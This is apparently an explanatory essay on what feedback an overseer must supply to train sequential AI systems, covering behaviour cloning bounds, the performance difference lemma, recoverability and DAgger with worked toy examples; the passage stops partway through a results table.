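# What kind of expert feedback oversight must supply for sequence-level alignment

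## What can an overseer tell a system that acts in many steps?

An AI system that writes a long answer, or works for an hour on a piece of software, learns to do so largely from feedback. In imitation learning, the feedback comes from a human or machine expert whose behaviour the system learns to reproduce. In reinforcement learning, the system makes its own attempts and receives a score for them. Developers of language models use both, and both require someone to decide what the overseer will supply: worked examples, comments on the system's own attempts, marks for single steps, or a grade at the end. These differ in how much effort they take to provide and how much a system can learn from them.

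The choice of feedback would matter less if the system's decisions didn't affect its later inputs. A program that labels photographs has no influence on which photograph comes next, but when a system acts in sequence, its actions affect which situations it will have to handle. Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that this breaks the assumption in ordinary supervised training that the inputs in training and in use come from the same distribution.

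For example, in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained language models to fix bugs by reading files, running tests and editing code over as many as 80 turns. In one session, the smaller model spent 29 turns looking for the bug without finding it. A stronger model then took over, found the bug, and wrote and tested a patch that fixed it. If the stronger model had worked alone, it would probably never have reached that position, so a recording of its work would not have shown how to recover from it. The researchers also compared whole sessions numerically and found that the two models' situations became less similar as the sessions went on.

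An answer in plain text works the same way, since each word the model writes becomes part of what it reads before writing the next. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to short words, and asked them at each turn to look up a word and add its number to a running total. They then changed the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history had no errors, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Larger models were no less affected by the planted errors, but models that reason before answering were less affected. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) repeats both findings. So a model's past mistakes need not make it more error-prone, but they still change its situation. For example, an agent that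 has edited the wrong file has to undo that edit, however well it reasons.

### Basic terms

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) sets out the usual vocabulary, which applies to both a model writing an answer and a coding agent. A state is everything the system has available when it acts. For the model, that means the prompt and the text so far; for the agent, it also includes the result of every command. An action is the next token (a word or part of one) or, if steps are counted more coarsely, the next turn. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each next action in each state, so a language model is a policy. The horizon, H, is the number of steps in a sequence, and a trajectory is a complete run of states and actions. The number of trajectories in the training data is n.

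J(π) is the total reward that a policy π earns on average, and R is the range of that total. If a coding session earns 1 when the patch passes its tests and 0 otherwise, then R = 1 however long the session lasts. If each of the H steps can earn up to 1, then R = H. The difference matters when comparing guarantees, because some of the apparent difficulty of long tasks comes only from the larger range of total reward.

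The expert is the overseer, treated as a policy for the learner to match. Foster and colleagues stress that the expert can be any policy and need not be optimal. Regret is how much less total reward the learner earns than a stated comparison policy. That policy is usually the expert, so regret is usually J(expert) − J(learner), where J is a policy's total reward.

### What the overseer gives, and at whose states

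The simplest feedback an overseer can give is the action to take in a given state. An overseer that is itself a model can instead give action probabilities, which also cover the alternatives it would have considered. A step-level value is the total reward expected after a given action if a named policy finishes the sequence. A step label marks a step as correct or incorrect but doesn't indicate its value or a better alternative. A final judgment is a single score, pass/fail mark or preference for a finished sequence.

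Robotics researchers divide this list more coarsely. In *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), corrective feedback concerns how to improve and evaluative feedback concerns how well the robot is doing. Writers on language models more often contrast "process supervision" with "outcome supervision". *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) defines process supervision as data with a reward for every step of a trajectory, and outcome supervision as data with only the sum of those rewards. A step's reward differs from its value, which also includes the rewards that follow. The value therefore depends on who takes the later steps. For example, a beginner may lose from a chess position that a grandmaster would win.

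The other axis is whose states the feedback concerns. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) separates demonstrations from corrections on this basis. A person gives a demonstration without reference to any particular attempt, whereas a correction improves on an imperfect attempt. In *Learning to search better than your teacher*, Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015) use separate terms for the two axes. The roll-in policy reaches the state, and the roll-out policy completes the sequence after the action in question.

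Driving lessons supply an example of every combination.

| What the overseer gives | At states the expert reached | At states the learner reached |
|---|---|---|
| An action | The instructor drives the route while the pupil watches (a demonstration) | The pupil drives and the instructor calls out "brake now" (a correction) |
| Action probabilities | At a junction on her own drive, the instructor remarks that she turns left here three times in four | She gives the same sort of odds at a junction the pupil reached by a wrong turn |
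| A step-level value | "If I turned off here, I would arrive ten minutes later" | "Turn off here and we lose ten minutes, even if I drive the rest" |
| A step label | A colleague ticks each manoeuvre in the instructor's drive | An examiner ticks or crosses each of the pupil's manoeuvres |
| A final judgment | A pass mark for the instructor's whole drive | Pass or fail at the end of the driving test |

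Some of these look odd but are useful. People don't normally grade the instructor, but Lauffer and colleagues did the equivalent when they ran the tests on patches from expert sessions and discarded the sessions whose patches failed.

The familiar ways of training a language model fit on the same grid. Supervised fine-tuning on good answers is behaviour cloning, which means supervised training on demonstrations. Reinforcement learning with a score at the end uses final judgments on-policy, meaning on sequences the learner itself produced. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares fine-tuning to watching a chess grandmaster, whose board positions a novice will rarely face, and reinforcement learning to playing many games without a coach. On-policy distillation uses a teacher model's probabilities as feedback on the student's own output. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation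 of Large Language Models* (2026), the makers of the Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 models all use it.

An example from Thinking Machines Lab shows that the form of feedback matters even when the states are identical. A small model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. Feedback based on a larger model's probabilities penalised the tokens that began the wrong reasoning, but barely penalised the wrong final answer, because it was predictable from the preceding text. A pass-or-fail grade would have marked that answer wrong without showing where the reasoning failed.

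### The performance difference lemma

Both axes appear in a single identity, which Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved for tasks without a fixed end. Write e for the expert's policy and π for the learner's. Let Qᵉ(s, a) be the average reward still to come if the learner takes action a in state s and the expert does everything afterwards. Let Vᵉ(s) be the same quantity when the expert chooses the action in s as well. The difference Qᵉ(s, a) − Vᵉ(s) is the advantage of a, which is negative for an action worse than the expert's usual choice. For a task of H steps, the form that Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, take as their starting point comes to this:

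J(e) − J(π) = Σₕ 𝔼[ Vᵉ(sₕ) − Qᵉ(sₕ, aₕ) ],  h = 1, …, H

The average 𝔼 is over the states sₕ and actions aₕ in the learner's own trajectories. The learner's shortfall is the sum of the losses from its actions in the states it visits, where each action is valued by the rewards the expert would earn by taking over after that action.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a short proof that needs little algebra. Suppose the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert acts for the rest. The total reward is J(e) when t = 0 and J(π) when t = H. Raising t by one changes a single action, at a state the learner has reached, and the expert still acts from then on. The reward lost by that change is one term of the sum, and the H terms add up to J(e) − J(π). Sun (2021) works through the algebra in *Note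 on Performance Difference Lemma*.

Because the identity is exact, it can be used to check what each kind of feedback leaves out. A demonstration gives the expert's actions at the states the expert visits, but the sum is over the states the learner visits. A correction is given at the learner's states, but if it consists only of an action, it shows that the learner and expert disagree and not whether the disagreement loses a second or the whole task. Step labels also leave out the size of the loss. A final judgment on the learner's work reflects everything its actions lost, but doesn't divide the total among the steps. Step-level values at the learner's states, computed with the expert finishing the task, are the terms of the sum.

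We can also write the shortfall over the expert's states, since the lemma holds for any two policies and we can swap their roles. But the values then become Q and V for the learner, which are the rewards to come if the learner finishes the task, and a recording of the expert does not contain those either. Kakade and Langford raised a related concern, which they called a "measure mismatch". A policy may have almost nothing left to gain at the states it visits now, but a great deal to gain at states that the best policy would visit. On-policy feedback is therefore not enough by itself if the learner's own future rewards set the values and the learner never reaches those states.

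### A twenty-step task

A toy task has H = 20 steps. At each step one action is right and the rest are wrong, and a wrong action puts the learner off track from that step on. Each step off track adds 1 to its loss. The expert always chooses the right action and has a loss of 0, while the worst learner has a loss of 20, so R = 20.

The task comes in two versions. In the unrecoverable version, one wrong action leaves the learner off track until the end, whatever it does next. In the recoverable version, a right action at any later step puts it back on track at once. Recoverability, μ, is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards. It is 20 in the unrecoverable version, because a wrong first step loses the reward for all twenty steps, and 1 in the recoverable version. Ross and colleagues note that real tasks can lie near either end. For a coding agent,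 deleting the only copy of a database is close to the unrecoverable version, and opening the wrong file is close to the recoverable one.

A learner that acts correctly for five steps and wrongly for the next fifteen loses 15 in both versions, but the lemma assigns the loss to different steps. In the version with no way back, step 6 accounts for all 15. The later terms are zero because even the expert could not reduce the loss after that step. In the recoverable version, the expert could have recovered at any step, so each of the fifteen wrong actions accounts for 1. Fourteen of those actions happen in states that the expert never enters.

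An overseer who comments only on the expert's states therefore covers the whole loss in one version and a fifteenth of it in the other. The type of feedback also matters. With no way back, leaving the track at step 6 costs 15 and leaving it at step 20 costs 1, but the corrections for the two mistakes look the same. Only values show the difference at each step, while a final score of −15 is the same in both versions.

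### What it means for training to converge

Training converges if regret to a stated comparison policy goes to zero as the amount of feedback grows. Which comparison is reasonable depends on Π, the set of policies the learner can represent. If Π contains the expert's policy, the expert is realizable, and a method can aim for zero regret to the expert. Otherwise the learner is misspecified, and training can in general aim only for zero regret to the best policy in Π. Viano and colleagues regard misspecification as typical of distillation, where a small model learns from a large one.

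"Regret" has a second, easily confused use in online learning, where an algorithm chooses a policy in each of many rounds and incurs a loss each time. The algorithm is "no-regret" if its average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Ross and colleagues built DAgger, an algorithm that collects expert actions at the states the learner visits, on a guarantee of this kind.

What a learner converges to depends on the feedback it gets. Suppose that the expert in the twenty-step task has a bad habit and leaves the track at step 18, with no way back. A learner that copies the expert perfectly has zero regret relative to it but still has a loss of 3, one for each step off the track. If the overseer instead scores finished attempts by the number of steps off the track, the natural comparison is with the best policy in Π, which may have no loss, although the learner must first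 find it. If the overseer only labels steps, all policies whose steps pass do equally well by that feedback, including one whose correct steps lead nowhere. To show why matching an expert may not be enough in practice, Chang and colleagues describe a company that already has a rule-based program for laying out its web page. A guarantee of doing almost as well as that program is useless to the company, which could keep using the program. Zero regret also doesn't establish that the expert's behaviour is what people ought to want.

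## Are demonstrations enough?

Demonstrations are often the easiest feedback to collect. The overseer only has to do the task, and for a language model, people have already written a vast amount of text that can be used as demonstrations. Behaviour cloning treats demonstrations as ordinary training examples, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the correct output. For more than a decade, theory suggested that this works badly on long tasks. A newer analysis is much more favourable to cloning, but it relies on assumptions about the expert and the learner that often fail in practice.

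### Why small errors can compound

Ross and Bagnell considered a clone that chooses the wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visits. A mistake may take the clone to a state that no demonstration covers, and it may then keep making mistakes until the end. The first mistake can happen at any of H steps, and if each step is worth up to 1, it can lose up to H in reward. Regret can therefore grow with εH². Because regret can't exceed the total reward, H, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives the bound as the smaller of H and εH², up to a constant factor.

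The twenty-step task with no way back shows the effect in numbers. Suppose the clone slips 1% of the time at each step while it is on track. The probability that its first slip comes at step t is 0.01 × 0.99ᵗ⁻¹, and that slip costs all the steps from t to the end, of which there are 21 − t. The expected loss is

Σₜ 0.01 × 0.99ᵗ⁻¹ × (21 − t) ≈ 1.97,  t = 1, …, 20

A program that labelled twenty unrelated photographs with the same error rate would make only 0.2 mistakes on average. Doubling the task to 40 steps raises the clone's expected loss almost fourfold, to 7.23. The growth slows only when nearly every run contains a slip. At 1,000 steps, the expected loss is about 901 out of a possible 1,000.

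The recoverable version, in which a single right action puts the learner back on track, is much easier only if the clone acts well when off track. If it were right 99% of the time there too, its expected loss would be only 0.2. But the expert in this task never leaves the track, so its demonstrations contain no example of getting back. A clone that always guesses wrongly off track has an expected loss of 1.97, exactly as if there were no way back.

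### How many demonstrations keep errors rare

This argument takes the error rate ε as given and doesn't account for how small ε becomes when the overseer supplies more demonstrations. Ross and Bagnell supported their bound with an example in which a learner with error rate ε loses about εH², but Rajaraman and colleagues pointed out that a learner that actually cloned the expert would have zero regret on that example after seeing a single demonstration.

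They then worked out the regret for tabular tasks, which have a finite number of states, |S|. In these tasks, seeing what the expert does in one state reveals nothing about what it does in any other state, or in the same state at a different step. If the expert is deterministic, a clone that copies it in every state the demonstrations cover makes mistakes only in the states they missed. With n demonstrations, the chance of being in such a state at a typical step is at most about |S|/n. Substituting this for ε gives a regret of about |S|H²/n.

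No other method can do better in the worst case, even one that runs n episodes itself and asks the expert what to do at every state it reaches. The proof uses states so rare that the learner probably never meets them in training. The learner has to guess what to do in them, and a wrong guess leads to a dead end with no further reward. A live expert helps little because it can't comment on states that never came up, and the expert couldn't escape the dead end either.

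In many real tasks an expert can recover from a mistake, as a driver can after drifting out of a lane. *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, by Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, therefore repeats the analysis for tasks with recoverability μ. A learner that can query the expert on its own states achieves a regret of about μ|S|H/n, while a learner that has only demonstrations can still have a regret of |S|H²/n. For a task with 1,000 steps and μ = 1, the two differ by a factor of about a thousand. The interactive result builds on DAgger's guarantee of regret at most μHε, where ε is the error rate on the learner's own states.

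Part of the difficulty is that the learner doesn't know where its actions lead. If it has an exact simulator, it can copy the expert in the states that the demonstrations cover and use simulated runs to choose its behaviour elsewhere. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) showed in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* that this reduces the regret to about |S|H^(3/2)/n for a deterministic expert, and that no method can achieve a lower power of H.

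These numbers do not apply directly to language models. In a tabular analysis, every possible text is a separate state, so |S| is enormous and the bounds give no useful guarantee. Language models can still learn because they generalise from one text to another and use the same parameters at every step. *On the Value of Interaction* already suggested how much sharing parameters matters. For experts that choose actions by a linear rule with d parameters, cloning has a regret of about dH²/n if each step has its own rule. If all steps share one rule, a suitable learner can reduce this to dH/n from demonstrations alone.

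### Whole trajectories as the unit of data

Foster, Block and Misra extended this improvement far beyond linear rules in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* They analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is also the standard loss for supervised fine-tuning. The learner picks the policy π in Π that minimises

−Σᵢ Σₕ log π(aₕⁱ | sₕⁱ)

where i runs over the n demonstrations and h over the steps in each. The loss is large whenever π gives a low probability to something the expert did.

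For a deterministic expert in Π, they showed that regret is at most about R log|Π|/n. This bound does not depend explicitly on the horizon, but R and the size of Π can. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) split the result into two theorems, one about how close the clone comes to the expert and one about how the remaining distance affects regret.

Adding up the log losses over a demonstration gives the negative log of the probability that π would choose all the demonstrated actions. The probability of the whole trajectory also depends on how the environment responds, but that part is the same for every policy, so minimising the loss is maximum likelihood estimation over whole trajectories. The data are n independent expert trajectories, and it doesn't matter that the steps within each one depend on each other.

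Closeness between two policies can then be measured by the squared Hellinger distance between their distributions over trajectories:

D = 1 − Σ_τ √(Pᵉ(τ) Pᵖ(τ))

Here Pᵉ(τ) and Pᵖ(τ) are the probabilities that the expert and the policy produce trajectory τ. D is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no trajectory in common.

Consider a policy at distance D from the expert, and divide its likelihood on a demonstration by the expert's. The square root of that ratio averages 1 − D. Over n independent demonstrations, the product of these square roots averages (1 − D)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nD). By Markov's inequality, the chance that the policy fits all the data at least as well as the expert is therefore at most e^(−nD). Summing this bound over the policies in Π shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy with D greater than log(|Π|/δ)/n fits worse than the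 expert. Since the expert is in Π, maximum likelihood won't select any of these policies, so the clone's distance from the expert is at most log(|Π|/δ)/n.

It remains to turn distance into lost reward. Let m be the probability that the clone would repeat every one of a deterministic expert's actions in a given trajectory. The average of 1 − m is the chance that the clone departs from the expert at any point, and D is the average of 1 − √m. Since 1 − m is never more than twice 1 − √m, the clone departs from the expert in at most a share 2D of its runs. Such a run can lose at most R, and the others lose nothing, so

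J(expert) − J(clone) ≤ 2R·D ≤ 2R log(|Π|/δ)/n

Suppose, for example, that Π contains 1,000 policies, there are 1,000 demonstrations, and δ is 5%. Then D is at most 0.0099, and the clone departs from the expert in at most 2% of runs. These bounds are the same whether the demonstrations have 20 steps or 2,000.

The classical calculation is still correct that if a clone slips 1% of the time at every step, its loss grows almost quadratically at first. The new analysis drops the assumption that the slip rate stays at 1% as tasks get longer. With shared parameters, a longer demonstration contains more evidence about the same rule, and the bound limits the chance of any slip in the whole run. In the example, the bound allows an average of roughly one slip in 1,000 steps for the short task and one in 100,000 for the long one.

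### The old and new bounds compared

How much the new bound gains depends on two things. The first is whether rewards are sparse, with one point for the finished task (R = 1), or dense, with up to one point for every step (R = H). The second is whether the policy uses the same parameters at every step. If it does, C stands for log|Π|. If it has a separate rule for each step, C₁ stands for the log of the number of rules available at one step, so log|Π| = H × C₁. The bounds below are for a deterministic expert and leave out constants and smaller logarithmic terms.

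| Task | Classical analysis | Log-loss analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Shared parameters, sparse rewards | HC/n | C/n |
| Shared parameters, dense rewards | H²C/n | HC/n |
| Separate rules, sparse rewards | HC₁/n | HC₁/n |
| Separate rules, dense rewards | H²C₁/n | H²C₁/n |

Sharing parameters saves a factor of H under either kind of reward. Without sharing there is no gain, and there couldn't be one in general, because a tabular learner with a separate rule for each step is a special case of the last row. For that learner, C₁ is |S| times the log of the number of actions, which gives the tabular limit of |S|H²/n again, apart from the logarithm. The linear growth that remains with shared parameters and dense rewards comes entirely from R. A longer task has more reward to lose, but the clone need not lose a larger share of it.

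These bounds are on the number of demonstrations, but longer demonstrations take more work to produce. If a coding session has ten times as many turns, producing the same n demonstrations may take the overseer ten times as much effort. C can also increase with the horizon if longer tasks require a richer set of policies. Neural networks have infinitely many possible settings, so a measure of how hard the policy set is to learn replaces log|Π|. This measure is difficult to calculate for a large model.

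### What a live expert can and can't add

Cloning does well under these conditions. Foster and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about Π, no method of querying a live expert can improve on the log-loss bound by more than a constant factor.

A small example shows why. Suppose a variant of the twenty-step task appears in each run with probability 1/n, and Π contains two policies that differ only on that variant. About 37% of the time, the variant never appears in n training runs, and the learner must choose between the two policies at random. If it chooses the wrong one, it loses all 20 points whenever the variant appears in use, so its average regret is at least about 0.18 × 20/n. Watching the learner instead of the expert doesn't help, because the environment determines when the variant appears. The result is the same even if each wrong action loses only 1 point and the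 expert could recover at any moment.

Live feedback can still help under further assumptions. In tabular tasks with separate rules for each step and a small μ, the interactive learner's μ|S|H/n is far better than the clone's |S|H²/n. The general lower bound therefore rules out a guarantee that live feedback always helps, but leaves open which kinds of task and policy benefit from it.

### Experts that don't always do the same thing

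Human writers can phrase one answer in many ways, and a teacher model usually samples its words at random. For such stochastic experts, the distance D shrinks at the same speed as before, but a small distance can allow more regret. The theorem that Sriraman and colleagues quote from the 2024 work gives a regret of about R√D plus a smaller term, or roughly R√(log|Π|/n). The regret still does not depend separately on the horizon. But reducing it to 1% of R now takes on the order of 10,000 × log|Π| demonstrations, compared with 100 × log|Π| for a deterministic expert.

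The clone has to estimate how often the expert chooses each action. If the expert chooses equally often between an action worth R and an action worth nothing, an estimate from n demonstrations will typically be off by about 1/(2√n), and errors that favor the worthless action reduce the clone's reward. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) notes that the 1/√n rate is unavoidable if the expert may be suboptimal. An optimal expert would mix only actions of equal value, so small errors in the estimate would not reduce reward.

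This is compatible with the 2020 tabular result, in which regret falls as |S|H² log(n)/n even for stochastic experts, because that bound applies to the average over many possible sets of demonstrations. In the example, a clone is as likely to choose the better action slightly too often as slightly too seldom, so the two kinds of error cancel in the average. They don't cancel for an overseer who trains one model from one set of demonstrations.

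### Experiments

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction about horizon in Walker2d, where a simulated two-legged robot learns to walk, and in the Atari game Beamrider. The expert in each case was a network trained by reinforcement learning. They trained clones with the log loss on different numbers of expert trajectories, and repeated this for episodes of different lengths. For a given number of trajectories, regret did not grow with episode length, contrary to what one would expect from the classical bound.

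They also tested text generation with a Dyck language, a formal language of brackets in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing one. The learner had to use the expert's examples to learn to continue a string correctly. They present this as further evidence that the analysis is relevant in practice, though matching brackets is a much narrower task than writing an essay or a proof.

Changing the length of the episodes tests one half of the theory. Testing the other half requires comparing cloning with on-policy feedback from the same expert. Sriraman and colleagues did this on two language-model tasks: adding 31 numbers modulo 7 and solving school math problems from the GSM-8K benchmark. Their on-policy method did about as well as cloning when the expert was clean or sampled its answers at an ordinary temperature. It had a clear advantage only when they made the expert noisy.

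Walker2d's success is slightly surprising because its actions are continuous forces rather than choices from a list. A clone almost never reproduces a real number exactly, so m in the proof above is zero and the bound becomes useless. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* reports that training with the log loss can't in general imitate a deterministic expert in such settings. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves the stronger result that errors can grow exponentially with the horizon even when the physical system is stable. This growth comes from feedback between the system and an imperfect policy. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) gives the simple intuition that fitting the expert's actions guarantees a match only near the expert's own trajectories.

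These are worst cases, and the Walker2d results suggest they needn't arise in practice. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning* also finds that expert data with good coverage prevents the errors from compounding, even in unstable systems. Language models choose from a finite list of tokens, so this particular objection doesn't apply to them.

### The two assumptions behind the result

Two other assumptions matter more for language models. One is that the expert belongs to Π. The proof uses this when maximum likelihood discards the bad policies, which happens only because the expert is a candidate that fits the data better than they do. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) observes that perfect imitation is often impossible, for example because a self-driving car perceives the road differently from the human driver it copies. A small model that learns from a much larger one may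 be in a similar position. If the expert is outside Π, the best available policy may fit the demonstrations poorly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that the error of next-token prediction relative to that policy can then grow with H.

The proof also shows that the clone will be close to the demonstrator, including any mistakes the demonstrator made. Sriraman and colleagues prove that if the overseer wants the behaviour of a clean expert but can only supply demonstrations with random errors, the number of demonstrations needed can grow exponentially with the horizon.

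## What do corrections at the learner's own states add?

The results on cloning limit how often a clone leaves the expert's path, but not what it does afterwards. In the recoverable version of the twenty-step task, the clone that slips 1% of the time on track and always guesses wrongly off it makes an average of 1.97 wrong choices per run, an error rate of about 9.9%. More demonstrations can make the first slip rarer, but none of them will contain an off-track state. A hundred runs of the clone would contain about 179 such states, and an expert who watched those runs could give the right action at every one.

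DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the standard method for collecting such corrections. It grew out of two earlier methods by Ross and Bagnell, both of which move gradually from the expert's policy to a learned one.

### Forward Training and SMILe

Forward Training learns a separate policy for each step. The first policy learns from the expert's actions at the first step. The learner then uses that policy to take the first step, the expert says what to do at the second, and a second policy learns from those answers. This continues to step H. Each policy trains on the kind of states it will encounter in use, including any that earlier policies reached by mistake, so it can learn how the expert recovers. But an 80-turn coding session would need 80 policies, trained one after another, and Ross and colleagues point out that the process can't stop early.

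SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning) avoids this by using a random mixture of policies at every step. At the start, the expert makes all the choices. In each round, a new policy learns to copy the expert on the states that the current mixture visits, then takes over a small part of the expert's share. If the first policy gets a share α, the expert still makes (1 − α)ⁿ of the choices after n rounds. With α = 0.1, that is 12% after 20 rounds. At the end, SMILe removes the expert and scales up the other shares. The theory requires an α of order 1/H² and about H² log H rounds, which is a lot for a long task. The final mixture also still contains the early policies, so it acts badly whenever it draws a bad one.

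### DAgger step by step

DAgger keeps the data from every round and trains one policy on all of it.

1. Collect demonstrations from the expert and train a first policy on them.
2. Run a mixture of expert and learner. At each step of round i, the expert acts with probability βᵢ and the learner acts otherwise.
3. Ask the expert for its action at every state these runs visited.
4. Add the answers to the data from all earlier rounds.
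5. Train a new policy on the whole collection, and go back to step 2.
6. After N rounds, keep the policy that performs best in a validation test.

The expert's answers in step 3 go into the data but don't change the run. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a driving game in which the teacher supplies a preferred steering angle while the learner's own angle steers the car. The car can therefore drift to the edge of the road, where the teacher's answers are most informative. Keeping the old data stops the learner from forgetting situations it has already learned to handle.

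The mixture in step 2 is optional. Early policies are poor and may spend whole runs in states that later policies never visit, so having the expert take some of the actions at first can help. Ross and colleagues require only that the average of the βᵢ goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. In the simplest version, the expert takes all the actions in the first round and none after that.

### From errors to lost reward

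The guarantee for DAgger has two parts. The first starts from the performance difference lemma, which adds up the learner's losses at the states it visits, with the expert taking over after each action. Suppose the expert is deterministic and the learner's action differs from the expert's at a share ε of the states in the learner's own runs. Where the two agree, the loss is zero. Where they differ, it is at most μ, by the definition of recoverability. Over H steps this gives

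J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ μHε

The ε in the classical bound for cloning, εH², is the error rate on the expert's states. For the clone in the twenty-step task, that rate is 1%, while the ε in the new bound is 9.9%. With μ = 1, the new bound gives 20 × 0.099 ≈ 1.97, which is exactly the clone's expected loss.

What remains is to find a policy with a low error rate on its own states, which change whenever the policy does.

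### An opponent who chooses the states

Ross and colleagues solved this by treating training as a game from online learning. In round i the learner commits to a policy πᵢ. An opponent then announces a loss function, and the learner pays the loss of πᵢ. Theorists have designed no-regret algorithms that do well in such games even when the opponent is hostile. For DAgger, the loss function in round i is the error rate on the states that πᵢ visits:

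Lᵢ(π) = the share of states in πᵢ's runs where π differs from the expert

The learner's loss is Lᵢ(πᵢ), the error rate of πᵢ on its own states. The first part of the guarantee requires this quantity. Nobody has to know how the states depend on the policy, because a no-regret algorithm works whatever the opponent picks.

Let ε_N be the error rate of the best single policy in Π on the states from all N rounds together. Let γ_N be the learner's average regret in the game. Then, by the definition of regret,

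(1/N) Σᵢ Lᵢ(πᵢ) = ε_N + γ_N

At least one of the N policies must do as well as their average. That policy has an error rate of at most ε_N + γ_N on the states it visits itself, so

J(expert) − J(best of the N policies) ≤ μH(ε_N + γ_N)

For a no-regret algorithm, γ_N goes to zero, leaving μHε_N. Picking one of the N policies at random for each run gives the same bound on average.

DAgger's rule of retraining on all the data so far is an online algorithm called Follow-the-Leader, because it always picks the policy that would have done best so far. It is a no-regret algorithm if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature never falls below a fixed positive value. After n rounds, one more round can then shift the minimum by only about 1/n, so the excess losses over N rounds add up to about log N, and γ_N is of order log N/N. A count of mistakes isn't convex, so in practice DAgger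 minimises a smooth loss that is never smaller than the number of mistakes.

The calculation so far assumes unlimited runs in each round. With m runs per round, random variation can add √(2 log(1/δ)/(mN)) to the error rate, where δ is the chance that the bound fails. In the recoverable twenty-step task, holding this term's contribution to 1 point with δ = 5% takes about 2,400 runs. This is a worst-case figure, and Ross and colleagues expected a finer analysis to reduce it.

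If Π contains the expert, ε_N is zero and only the regret from learning remains. Foster and colleagues give a regret of about μH log|Π|/n for a suitably configured DAgger when the expert labels all the states in n runs. With dense rewards and μ = 1, this is no better than the log-loss result for cloning. In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang (2024) instead have the expert label one randomly chosen state per run and update the learner at once. They prove a regret of about μH log|Π|/N for N labelled states. Each run supplies one label, so for the same number of runs the bound matches that for full labelling with H times fewer labels. In tests on simulated robots with 1,000-step episodes, their method matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labels, though it gained less on the easier ones. These comparisons count labels and do not account for how much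 a label costs relative to a demonstration.

### Small and large μ

Recoverability determines how much a low error rate on the learner's own states helps. In the recoverable version of the twenty-step task, μ is 1. Suppose corrections have taught the learner to choose correctly 99% of the time, both on and off track. It then makes an average of 0.2 wrong choices per run, each adding 1 to its loss. Errors no longer compound, and the expected loss falls from 1.97 to 0.2, which matches the bound of 1 × 20 × 0.01.

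In the version with no way back, μ equals H, and a learner that slips 1% of the time still loses 1.97 on average. The bound is now 20 × 20 × 0.01 = 4, the same as the classical bound for cloning. Corrections at the 179 off-track states in a hundred runs don't help, because no action there changes the outcome. The overseer would do better to use that time making the first slip rarer.

Most tasks are somewhere in between. If the expert lost five points while recovering from a mistake, μ would be 5 and the bound would be 1. Ross and colleagues show that μ doesn't grow with H when the expert can soon return from a mistake to the states it would have reached anyway. The range of total reward also limits μ. In a coding session that gives a reward of 1 for a working patch, deleting the only copy of the database reduces the reward by 1, however many turns are left.

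The value of these corrections depends on how well the expert can recover from mistakes, because the learner can only copy a recovery that the expert knows. An expert who rarely makes mistakes may have had little practice at undoing them. The same issue arises when the expert is a model. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) includes the teacher's recoverability in its regret analysis.

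### Kart racing, Super Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a handwriting task. In the first game, Super Tux Kart, a person steered a kart around a track floating in space, where the kart could fall off at any point. The learner was a linear function that turned a 25-by-19-pixel image into a steering angle five times a second. Each method trained for 20 rounds, with one lap, or about 1,000 images, per round.

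The clone didn't improve with more data because the demonstration laps were all alike and didn't show how to get back to the middle of the track. Bagnell reports that it fell three to four times per lap, and rules out two ordinary explanations. The clone wasn't overfitting, because its error on images held back from training was close to its error on the training images. A linear function was also good enough for the task, since DAgger succeeded with one. After 20 rounds, SMILe still fell about twice per lap. DAgger almost never fell after 5 rounds, and never after 15.

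In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the consequences of each action. The learner saw only features of the screen and decided which of four buttons to press. Stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. After 20 rounds of 5,000 examples, DAgger's Mario travelled 2,980 units on average, or 3,030 when the expert's share of the actions halved each round. DAgger outperformed SMILe and every tested setting of SEARN, an older method that also mixes policies.

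In this game, the clone failed mainly by getting stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so its demonstrations never showed Mario standing right next to one. With the iterative methods, the learner got stuck in early rounds, received the expert's action for that position, and learned to get out. Letting the expert act part of the time helped slightly, because without it early runs produced many examples of Mario stuck at the same spot. But when the expert's share fell by only a tenth each round, the learner improved much more slowly and was still improving when the experiment ended.

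The third task was to read about 6,600 handwritten words letter by letter, using the previous predicted letter as a clue to the next.

| Method | Letters read correctly |
|---|---|
| Each letter read on its own | 82% |
| Cloning, with the correct previous letter given in training | 83.6% |
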